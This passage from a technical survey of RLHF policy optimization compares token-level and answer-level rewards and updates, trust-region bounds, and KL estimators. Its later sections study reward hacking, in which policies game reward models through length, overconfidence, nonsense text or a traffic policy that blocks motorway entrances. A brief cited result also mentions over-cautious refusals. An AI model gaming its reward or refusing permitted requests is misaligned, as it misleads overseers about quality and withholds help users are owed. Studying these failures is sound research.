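where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* works out what this means for a reasoning model. With 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the error could be as large as 1,677, although the reward itself is never more than 1. Such a bound is vacuous, since it would permit any outcome. At 100 tokens the same formula gives 0.99, so the guarantee is weak even for short answers.

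The paper derives tighter bounds. One uses the chain rule for KL divergence to show that the change in the preceding text grows only with the square root of its length, which lowers the figure to 35. Another uses the divergence between whole answers and gives 8.2, or 4.1 if one measures total variation directly. The paper describes its guarantees as non-vacuous, but at these settings even the bound of 4.1 would guarantee an improvement only if the surrogate predicted a gain of more than 4.1, which is impossible when rewards range from 0 to 1.

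These bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which PPO's clipping does not control. Clipping also limits the probability ratio in only one direction. For example, rounding differences might make a token 900 times as likely in the program that computes gradients as in the program that wrote it. If the answer has a negative advantage, PPO uses the full ratio of 900. Ignoring that one token would prevent the huge gradient but leave the two policies as far apart as before. Trust Region Masking therefore discards an entire answer if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

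In tests on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, masking kept training stable, while PPO's clipping made the mismatch grow and the scores fall. One of the thresholds was 0.05, which is 500 times the divergence in the worked example, so the experiment is evidence that discarding answers helps stability but does not test the guarantee. The paper notes that the guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold on every text the policy could reach, in which case there would be nothing to mask. Masking also rejects long answers more often, because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If one token in 10,000 did so at random, masking would reject 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers. The paper proposes variants that remove this bias.

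### The token-level update as an approximation

Five months after GSPO, the same team at Alibaba defended the token-level update. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, again with Zheng as first author, starts from the exact sequence-level ratio and writes each token's ratio as 1 + *d*ₜ. Multiplying out gives

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+d_t) = 1 + \sum_{t} d_t + \sum_{s<t} d_s d_t + \dots$$

The approximation drops the products of deviations, so the gradient of the expected reward becomes

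$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\prod_t \rho_t\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla\rho_t\Big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t\rho_t\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a token-level objective that gives every token the whole answer's reward. On this account, using different units is not a mistake, and the token-level gradient points in the right direction as long as the two policies are close.

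*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact size of what the approximation leaves out. With *J* for the expected reward,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big]$$

The last term multiplies the change at each token by the change in everything after it. If two tokens both have a ratio of 1.1, the answer's probability rises by 21%, but the approximation gives 20% because it leaves out the product 0.1 × 0.1.

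*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* splits each token's ratio into two factors, one for each reason the approximation can fail. The first factor measures the numerical discrepancy between the program that writes answers and the program that trains on them. The second measures staleness, which is how far the policy has moved since it wrote the answers. MoE models make both problems worse, because a small numerical difference or a small update can send a token to different experts.

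The team tested this on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. They had the model write answers at a lower numerical precision than it used in training to make the discrepancy large. Their baseline, MiniRL, is a plain token-level method with importance ratios and clipping. With one update per batch, it was the most stable method and scored best. Removing the correction for the discrepancy made training collapse quickly. Dividing each answer's loss by its length, as GRPO and GSPO both do, left training stable but lowered the scores.

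With two or more updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and Routing Replay. At two updates, replaying the experts selected by the training program worked best. At four and eight, replaying those selected by the program that generated the answers did better. The drawback of replay is that the update trains a slightly different policy from the one that will run with freely chosen experts. With one update per batch, replay brought no gain.

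### Limiting divergence instead of ratios

*Rethinking the Trust Region* also keeps the token-level update but replaces the clipping rule. PPO measures how far the policy has moved by the ratio of the sampled token's new probability to its old one, which is a poor measure of how much the whole distribution has changed. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved. PPO therefore limits updates to rare tokens that may be useful and allows the changes most likely to destabilize the model.

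The paper's method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks an update if it would move a token's probability further from its original value and the original and current distributions already differ by more than a threshold. Comparing full distributions over a vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. That version worked about as well as one that tracked the 20 most likely tokens.

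For a stability test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but MiniRL collapsed, even though it had been the most stable method in the Qwen team's tests. The researchers traced the failure to MiniRL's clipping, which measures change from probabilities that the training program recomputes rather than from those of the program that wrote the answers. When they made DPPO use the recomputed probabilities, it collapsed too.

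In an unstable method without any clipping, at most 0.5% of updates lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in an answer with a negative advantage. Blocking only those updates was enough to stabilize training. In larger tests on MoE models, DPPO without Routing Replay outperformed the baselines that used it.

DPPO spreads one whole-answer advantage over token-level updates, just as GRPO does, yet it stays stable. This is evidence against the principle Zheng and colleagues drew from GRPO's collapses. Trust-region theory does not settle the dispute. *Rethinking the Trust Region* proves a bound that depends on the average distance per token and needs no limit on the largest per-token distance, so it gives no reason to discard whole answers. But for an answer of 4,096 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the bound falls below 1 only if the average total variation per token is under 0.00006.

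### Rewards for single tokens

The researchers who refine the reward are more concerned with credit assignment (working out which choices led to a result) than with stale samples. Suppose an answer involves ten choices, each good or bad, and its score is the number of good ones. A score of 6 does not show which six were good. The update encourages or discourages all ten together, and telling the good choices from the bad requires many answers with different combinations. With a reward for each choice, one answer is enough to judge all ten.

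*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) objects that common RLHF code gives the learned score only at the last token, although PPO suits problems with a reward at every step. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO on the preference data. RTO then uses the log-ratio between that model and the reference policy as a reward for each token, and trains the policy on these rewards with PPO.

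The token-level derivation of DPO implies that a perfectly trained model's log-ratios would reward or penalize a token as soon as it improves or spoils an answer. When the model is trained on ordinary preference data, the log-ratios also depend on how the network happens to generalize.

RTO outperformed PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers. It reached PPO's level with an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off. The credit-assignment argument predicts that RTO would need less data. But the two methods differ in more than the unit, because RTO's log-ratios add up to the DPO model's score for the answer, which differs from the reward model's score in standard PPO. Part of the gain may come from this second score.

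### Splitting a score by sentence and by gradient

*S2T-RLHF* also splits the reward but warns against dividing it directly among tokens. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and those are properties of sentences. A single token often has no meaning that people could have a preference about. Splitting a noisy score into units smaller than the ones people judge can amplify the noise.

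The method therefore splits the score in two stages. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the reward model's score changes as the language model's representation of the sentence's meaning changes. From these changes it estimates each sentence's influence, then uses a formula from bargaining theory to turn the influences into shares of the score. The formula balances the shares so that one striking sentence does not receive nearly all of the score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, and the shares always add up to the original score.

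In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF's answers in about 53% of comparisons and standard RLHF's answers in 36.5%, with ties in the rest. S2T-RLHF won about 49% of comparisons and lost 41.6% against a version that refined only the token rewards. The token-only version was more prone to early instability at aggressive settings, and other token-level methods collapsed at high learning rates. The results support finer rewards only up to a point, since training was least stable when rewards were split by token.

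Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, work with tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A language model acts as judge and decides whether an answer meets a written criterion. Normally training uses only the verdict. Grad2Reward also asks how strongly each token affected it. Each token enters the judge as a list of numbers, its embedding *e*ₜ, and one backward pass through the judge gives the gradient *g*ₜ of the verdict's log-probability with respect to that embedding. The token's share of the reward is

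$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(g_t^\top e_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_k^\top e_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y)$$

where τ controls how unequal the shares are. The product of gradient and embedding estimates how much the verdict would change if the embedding were zero. This is another first-order approximation, but over a long distance, since setting an embedding to zero is not a small change. The formula also makes every share positive. In an answer that earns a positive reward, even a token that counted against the verdict gets a little of it.

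The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the gains cannot come from a stronger teacher. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Grad2Reward scored 3.8 points higher on the medical benchmark HealthBench than RuscaRL, a strong method that uses whole-answer rewards. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, it led RuscaRL by 1.1 points (55.0 to 53.9). Grad2Reward also needed substantially fewer training steps than the methods that use whole-answer rewards.

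### Granularity coupling

Changing the unit of either the reward or the update affects what the other can do. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) sort methods by which factor in the expected reward they act on, the probability of an answer or its score. Importance ratios and clipping act on the probability, while reward splitting and credit assignment act on the score. They argue that some failures involve both factors and that fixing only one leaves instability in the other, so developers have to design the two together.

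Granularity coupling is a failure of this kind that comes from the choice of units. Adopting half of each group's proposal can lose the benefits of both. If a developer gives each token its own reward but clips whole answers, one clipping decision can discard a thousand token rewards. If the developer instead gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage but clips token by token, clipping removes some tokens and keeps others regardless of which ones helped.

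Several methods set the units for reward and update separately. Zheng and colleagues relax their own principle that the units should match in a variant called GSPO-token, which keeps one importance ratio per answer but allows a different advantage for each token. They designed it for tasks such as multi-turn conversations, where a single advantage may be too coarse. *HISPO* (2026) argues for segments of an answer as a middle unit for the importance ratio, much as S2T-RLHF uses sentences as a middle unit for the reward.

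### Stability, efficiency and specification gaming

The results for GSPO, SPPO, Trust Region Masking, MiniRL and DPPO on mathematics concern stability and efficiency. Both the training reward and the mathematics benchmarks check the final answer. When these runs collapsed, the model lost the ability to solve problems, whereas a model that games its reward keeps scoring well. *Rethinking the Trust Region* also trained models with a learned reward model, and DPPO raised that reward faster and higher than GRPO did. This could mean better answers or faster exploitation of the reward model's errors, but one of the trained models also won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, with or without a correction for length, which makes gross exploitation unlikely.

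The results for RTO, S2T-RLHF and Grad2Reward cover efficiency and answer quality, and those for S2T-RLHF also cover stability. All three used judges other than the training reward, so the gains are not just higher scores from the model that supplied the reward. But win rates at the end of training do not show how soon reward hacking would begin under each method with further optimization.

Changing the unit alone is also unlikely to protect against errors in the reward model. If a reward model scores a confident but false answer 0.5 too high, GSPO applies the excess to the whole answer and S2T-RLHF divides it among the sentences, but the total excess is 0.5 in both cases.

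Splitting a whole-answer score across tokens can add an incentive to write longer answers. In Grad2Reward, a token's return is the sum of the shares from that token to the end. Suppose the shares are equal and a 10-token answer and a 20-token answer both score 1. If the model stops at token 10, that token's return is 0.1. If it continues to token 20, the return at token 10 is 0.55, because the sum now covers 11 of the 20 shares. The extra tokens reduce the shares of the first nine, but the return at token 10 doesn't include that loss, so it favors the longer answer even though both answers score the same. Real shares are unequal, so the strength of the effect depends on how the judge's gradients distribute the credit.

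## The view that the reward is at fault, whatever its unit

Changing the unit of the reward or the update doesn't fix the reward model's errors. A third view of the mismatch is that most gaming begins with these errors, and that the unit mainly affects how fast and how smoothly a policy learns to exploit them. The research behind this view rarely mentions units. Its evidence comes from experiments that change either the reward or the algorithm, keeping the other fixed, to see which change stops the gaming.

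### Length bias in reward models

By 2023, researchers had often noticed that RLHF makes answers longer but largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of PPO's benefit came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences).

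They grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that remained when they compared answers of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, which depends only on how close an answer's length is to a target *L*. The win rates below compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by language models.

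| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens per answer after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced six of the eight points that PPO gained on WebGPT, and the whole gain on the other two datasets. Any preference the judges have for long answers cannot fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text than the length-only policy but a lower win rate. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy wrote longer answers but won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that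 the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

They then looked for the source of the bias. Tripling the KL coefficient, leaving long answers out of the updates, subtracting a length penalty and rescaling the reward all failed to remove it. In some of these runs the model learned nothing, and in the rest its answers still became longer than the original model's. In the preference data, the longer answer was preferred in only 56% of pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

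On Stack, balancing the data by length lowered the correlation to −0.09. PPO's answers were then 148 tokens long, shorter than the original model's, and beat those from standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. The algorithm and its units had not changed, so this is good evidence that the reward model caused the growth in length on that dataset. Balancing worked less well on RLCD, where the correlation stayed at 0.62, and on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely above chance.

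### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

If answers are too long, developers can penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that such a correction can push the policy towards a different error in the same reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and scored the answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. From each score they subtracted λ × (number of tokens)/100, where λ is the strength of the length penalty (unrelated to the λ in GAE). They tested strengths of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. At λ = 8, each token lowers the score by 0.08, so a 170-token answer loses 13.6. The total penalty is the same whether training subtracts it once or token by token, so the unit is unlikely to explain the results.

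The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and a probability that it was correct, and on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives averages over the seeds, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
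| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |

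Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means its confidence carries no information. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the model was also more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objected showed no consistent trend.

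Lamparth and colleagues explain the result through hedging. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and hedges use tokens, so a length penalty further favors dropping them. The researchers did not test whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence for its reward. Their explanation also fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because leaving out a hedge does not make an answer wrong. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase. A penalty this strong may simply have damaged the model's free-form answers, although the steady MMLU score is evidence against a general loss of ability.

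The changes in confidence and accuracy at λ = 4 were at or near the limit of statistical significance, and the experiment covered only one dataset, one reward model and one policy. A test with another algorithm gives some support. According to Lamparth and colleagues, in 2025 Miao and colleagues retested a length penalty with PPO on three other models. Win rates still fell late in training, and this time the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals.

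### Why tests on a fixed dataset miss the change

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might confirm that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But the policy's answers change during training, and the correction may work differently on the new ones.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the fixed set can rule this out, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. Their proof uses a reward model that adds up three features of an answer, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality is valuable, and the correction removes length from the sum. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 among the reference policy's answers. With β = 1, removing length changes the trained policy's average quality by minus the correlation between length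 and quality in those answers. Quality therefore rises by 0.5 if longer answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, and falls by 0.5 if the correlation is +0.5. The same rule applies to confidence, so if the reference policy's longer answers are more hedged, removing length makes the trained policy more confident. The fixed set and its scores are identical in these cases, because only the reference policy differs.

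The proof relies on a fixed set of answers that does not come from the reference policy. If the answers do come from that policy, developers who know β can reweight them to estimate what the optimized policy will write, but the estimate becomes unreliable once the optimized policy has moved far from the reference. The more direct test is to train a policy, or at least select answers with the corrected reward model, and then measure correctness and several possible biases in the resulting answers. This test still misses any bias that developers don't measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

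They also retested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations were calculated across answers to different prompts, but training compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four most recent reward models now scored shorter answers higher on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same four scored longer answers higher, and the correlation was also stronger than before.

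This retest used best-of-*N* selection, which draws several answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others. Best-of-*N* selection involves no token-level penalties, value estimates or updates, so the scores were at fault where it picked worse answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

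The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to text that the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence, while its true quality stays at the reference policy's level.

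Suppose that a reference answer scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail, or e^(−*t*), which is a light one. A new policy produces answers above *t* with probability 1/*t* and otherwise leaves the distribution unchanged. In both cases its average score rises by a nearly constant amount at every threshold, about 1.5 with the heavy tail and 1 with the light one. The KL divergence it needs for this is very different:

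| Threshold *t* | New share of answers above *t* | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.992 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.999 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the penalty arbitrarily small by producing rarer and more extreme answers. Producing them three times as often triples the gain, and the penalty still shrinks towards zero as *t* grows.

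Penalizing each token instead of the whole answer does not help. The proof constructs a distribution over whole answers. A language model can reproduce it exactly by giving each token the probability that distribution assigns it given the preceding text. By the chain rule, the expected token penalties then add up to the expected whole-answer penalty, which is tiny.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to a bell curve. When they searched for token sequences with extreme scores, they found only modest ones, in very improbable text. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the score. The search covered a tiny part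 of the possible text, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that quality will improve either. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. But real errors are probably not independent. In an example adapted from the paper, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one unit of average quality, and it makes no errors on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary answers that the model happens to overrate, so choosing ever higher scores never raises average quality much above 1. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why over-optimization occurs even with light-tailed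 reward models.

A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, since no answer can then score high enough to outweigh the penalty for its rarity. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They subtracted a reference answer's score from each answer's score and passed the difference through the logistic curve, which limits the reward to between 0 and 1. After PPO training with this reward, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model won 70.8% of length-controlled comparisons with its starting point on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.1% after training on the raw scores. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace, one policy trained on the raw scores wrote a nearly meaningless string of technical and space-related words.

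For a given reference answer, the logistic curve preserves the reward model's ranking, including its mistakes, and changes only how much an extreme score counts. Clipping the scores to within one standard deviation of their running average did not help, perhaps because those limits rise along with the scores. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the logistic curve's improvement to a more stable critic, since very large rewards make returns hard to predict. The improvement therefore does not show that the errors were heavy-tailed.

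### Penalizing the states a policy visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, would change what the penalty measures. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy, such as the reference policy in RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed made cars block the motorway entrances, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster while everyone else waited.

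A penalty on action choices can miss this sort of drift because small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment whose proxy reward counted the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its choices, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. Their objective is

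$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where *J* is the average proxy reward, μ describes how often a policy visits each state and action, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and *r* is its correlation with the true reward. They prove that if this objective exceeds the base policy's own proxy reward, the true reward has improved too. With a correlation of 0.9, λ is 0.44σ, and with 0.5 it is 0.87σ, so a weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

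The objective also replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which grows much faster when the policy makes a rare event common. In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence is about 100 at the first threshold, 1,000 at the second and 10,000 at the third, so the penalty increases as the strategies become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on visited states would have the same weakness as one on actions, so switching to states is not enough by itself to prevent the heavy-tailed failure.

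In the diabetes simulation, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after training on the proxy without a penalty. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and the χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The gain from χ² was much smaller in RLHF. With a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, χ² reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without any penalty. The KL result varied by 0.27 between seeds, so the difference of 0.13 is weak evidence for χ².

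Laidlaw and colleagues explain why switching the penalty to states does not help RLHF. They treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, with the whole answer as one action. Since the policy does not choose the prompt, penalizing states and actions together is the same as penalizing actions alone. They expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where one action affects what the agent encounters next.

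### The same reward under different algorithms

If errors in the reward cause gaming, gaming should still occur when the algorithm changes. Fu and colleagues trained four models on raw reward scores with PPO, GRPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older method that has a critic but does not clip its updates. In the table, a falling win rate against the starting model counts as gaming if the reward score rose and as collapse if the reward score also fell.

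| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Gaming | Gaming, then collapse | Slight gaming late in training |
| Gemma2-9B | Gaming, then collapse | Score rose without a higher win rate, then collapse | Slight gaming late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Gaming, then collapse | No clear gaming | Gaming; win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | None | None |

Llama3.1-8B gamed its reward under both PPO, with its per-token advantages, and GRPO, with one advantage per answer. Errors in the reward model explain this more easily than the unit of the advantage does. But the reward does not explain why the Gemma models in the table gamed the same scores much less under GRPO, or why none of the GRPO runs collapsed. Unstable value estimates could account for the collapses, since GRPO has no critic. Learning rates and training times also differed between algorithms, so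 the comparison is imperfect. Each base model also had its own reward model, so Qwen's good results could be due to either one.

This view is harder to defend when the reward depends only on correctness. A checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one does so regardless of length. Answers can still become longer or shorter during training, which may be harmless, for example if longer reasoning solves more problems. To tell whether the update is responsible, researchers have to keep the checker, the model and the data fixed and change only how they average the token losses. If answer length then changes without a matching change in accuracy, the reward cannot be the cause.

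## Where the per-token KL penalty is applied and how it can be exploited

Researchers can test the KL penalty in the same way, by keeping the checker, the model and the data fixed and changing only how the code computes the penalty. By the chain rule, the expected token penalties add up to the divergence between whole answers. But training code has only one sampled token at each position, so it must estimate the divergence from that token. The effect of the penalty depends on which formula the code uses for the estimate and where it applies the result. One combination gives no penalty on average, and another can push the policy away from the reference policy.

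### Two estimators and two placements

For a sampled token, let *w* be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy being trained. The two common estimators are

$$K1 = -\log w, \qquad K3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the four-token example, and it can be negative. K3 adds *w* − 1, which averages zero over tokens sampled from the policy and keeps the estimate from falling below zero. In the two-token language, where the policy starts with *a* 80% of the time and the reference policy 50%, K1 for the first token is 0.470 for *a* and −0.916 for *b*, while K3 is 0.095 for *a* and 0.584 for *b*. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.193, the true divergence.

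Developers like K3 because it usually varies less from sample to sample. In this example its standard deviation is 0.20, compared with 0.55 for K1. K3 loses this advantage when the two distributions are far apart. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled from a bell curve much narrower than the reference curve. In four runs, K3's standard deviation ranged from 1.5 to 27, while K1's stayed near 0.7.

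The KL estimate can go in the reward or in the loss. If it goes in the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number and subtracts β times that number from the score. The update then makes heavily penalized answers less likely, just as it does with low-scoring ones. If it goes in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate along with the rest of the loss. PPO usually puts K1 in the reward, and GRPO puts K3 in the loss.

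### What each placement leaves out

The policy affects the expected penalty in two ways. It determines how often each answer occurs, and it enters the estimate *K*(*y*) for that answer. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)K(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\nabla K(y) + \sum_y K(y)\nabla\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla K\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The last step uses ∇π = π∇log π. The first term describes how the estimate changes for a fixed text, and the second describes the effect of changes in how likely each text is. Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the random sampling of tokens, so a penalty in the loss supplies only the first term. A penalty in the reward supplies only the second.

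For K1, the first term is zero. The reference policy does not change during training, so ∇K1 is simply ∇log π(*y*), and its average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

K1 therefore adds noise when it is placed in the loss, with no average effect on the policy. Placing it in the reward gives the full KL gradient, because the term this leaves out averages to zero.

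For K3, neither term is zero. Differentiating one token's K3 gives (1 − *w*)∇log π(*y*ₜ). Averaged over the tokens the policy could choose, this equals the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which weights tokens by how often the reference policy would choose them. The intended penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). K3 in the loss also treats the text before each token as fixed, so it ignores how a token affects the divergence of later ones.

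The two-token language shows the size of these errors. Its second token has a divergence of 0.368 after *b* and none after *a*. The table gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of starting with *a*. A positive number means training lowers the probability of starting with *a* from 80% towards the reference policy's 50%.

| Penalty | Gradient for the first choice |
|---|---|
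| Exact divergence between whole answers | 0.163 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.163 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.137 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 |
| K3 in both | 0.163 |

The exact value is 0.8 × 0.2 times the difference in total expected log-ratio between starting with *a* and starting with *b*. That difference is 0.470 − (−0.916 + 0.368) = 1.018. K3 in the loss gives a value almost twice as large, partly because it uses the forward divergence and partly because it omits the 0.368 expected from the tokens after *b*. K3 in the reward gives the wrong sign. It penalizes *b* more than *a* because *b* has become rare, so the update makes *b* even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference policy.

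### Training with each combination

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) first tested the theory on a toy model that generates strings of zeros and ones. The chance of a one depends on how many ones came before, so early tokens affect later divergence, but the exact gradient is still easy to calculate. Across 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, only K1 in the reward had a consistently small bias, and K3 in the reward had the largest. K1 in the loss had relatively low variance but a large bias, because its average gradient estimate is zero whatever the true gradient is.

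They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each model wrote five answers of up to 1,024 tokens to each problem, and a checker compared each final answer with the known solution. The baseline for each answer was the average score of the other four. Every update used fresh answers, so stale samples could not affect the comparison.

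K1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at every value except 0.1 for Llama. Where training stayed stable, the results resembled training without a penalty, as the theory predicts. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β in both models. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and both did better with a smaller β.

Shah and colleagues compared these two stable combinations, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy throughout, and the table shows its average gain.

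| Model | Relative gain, mathematics | Relative gain, science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

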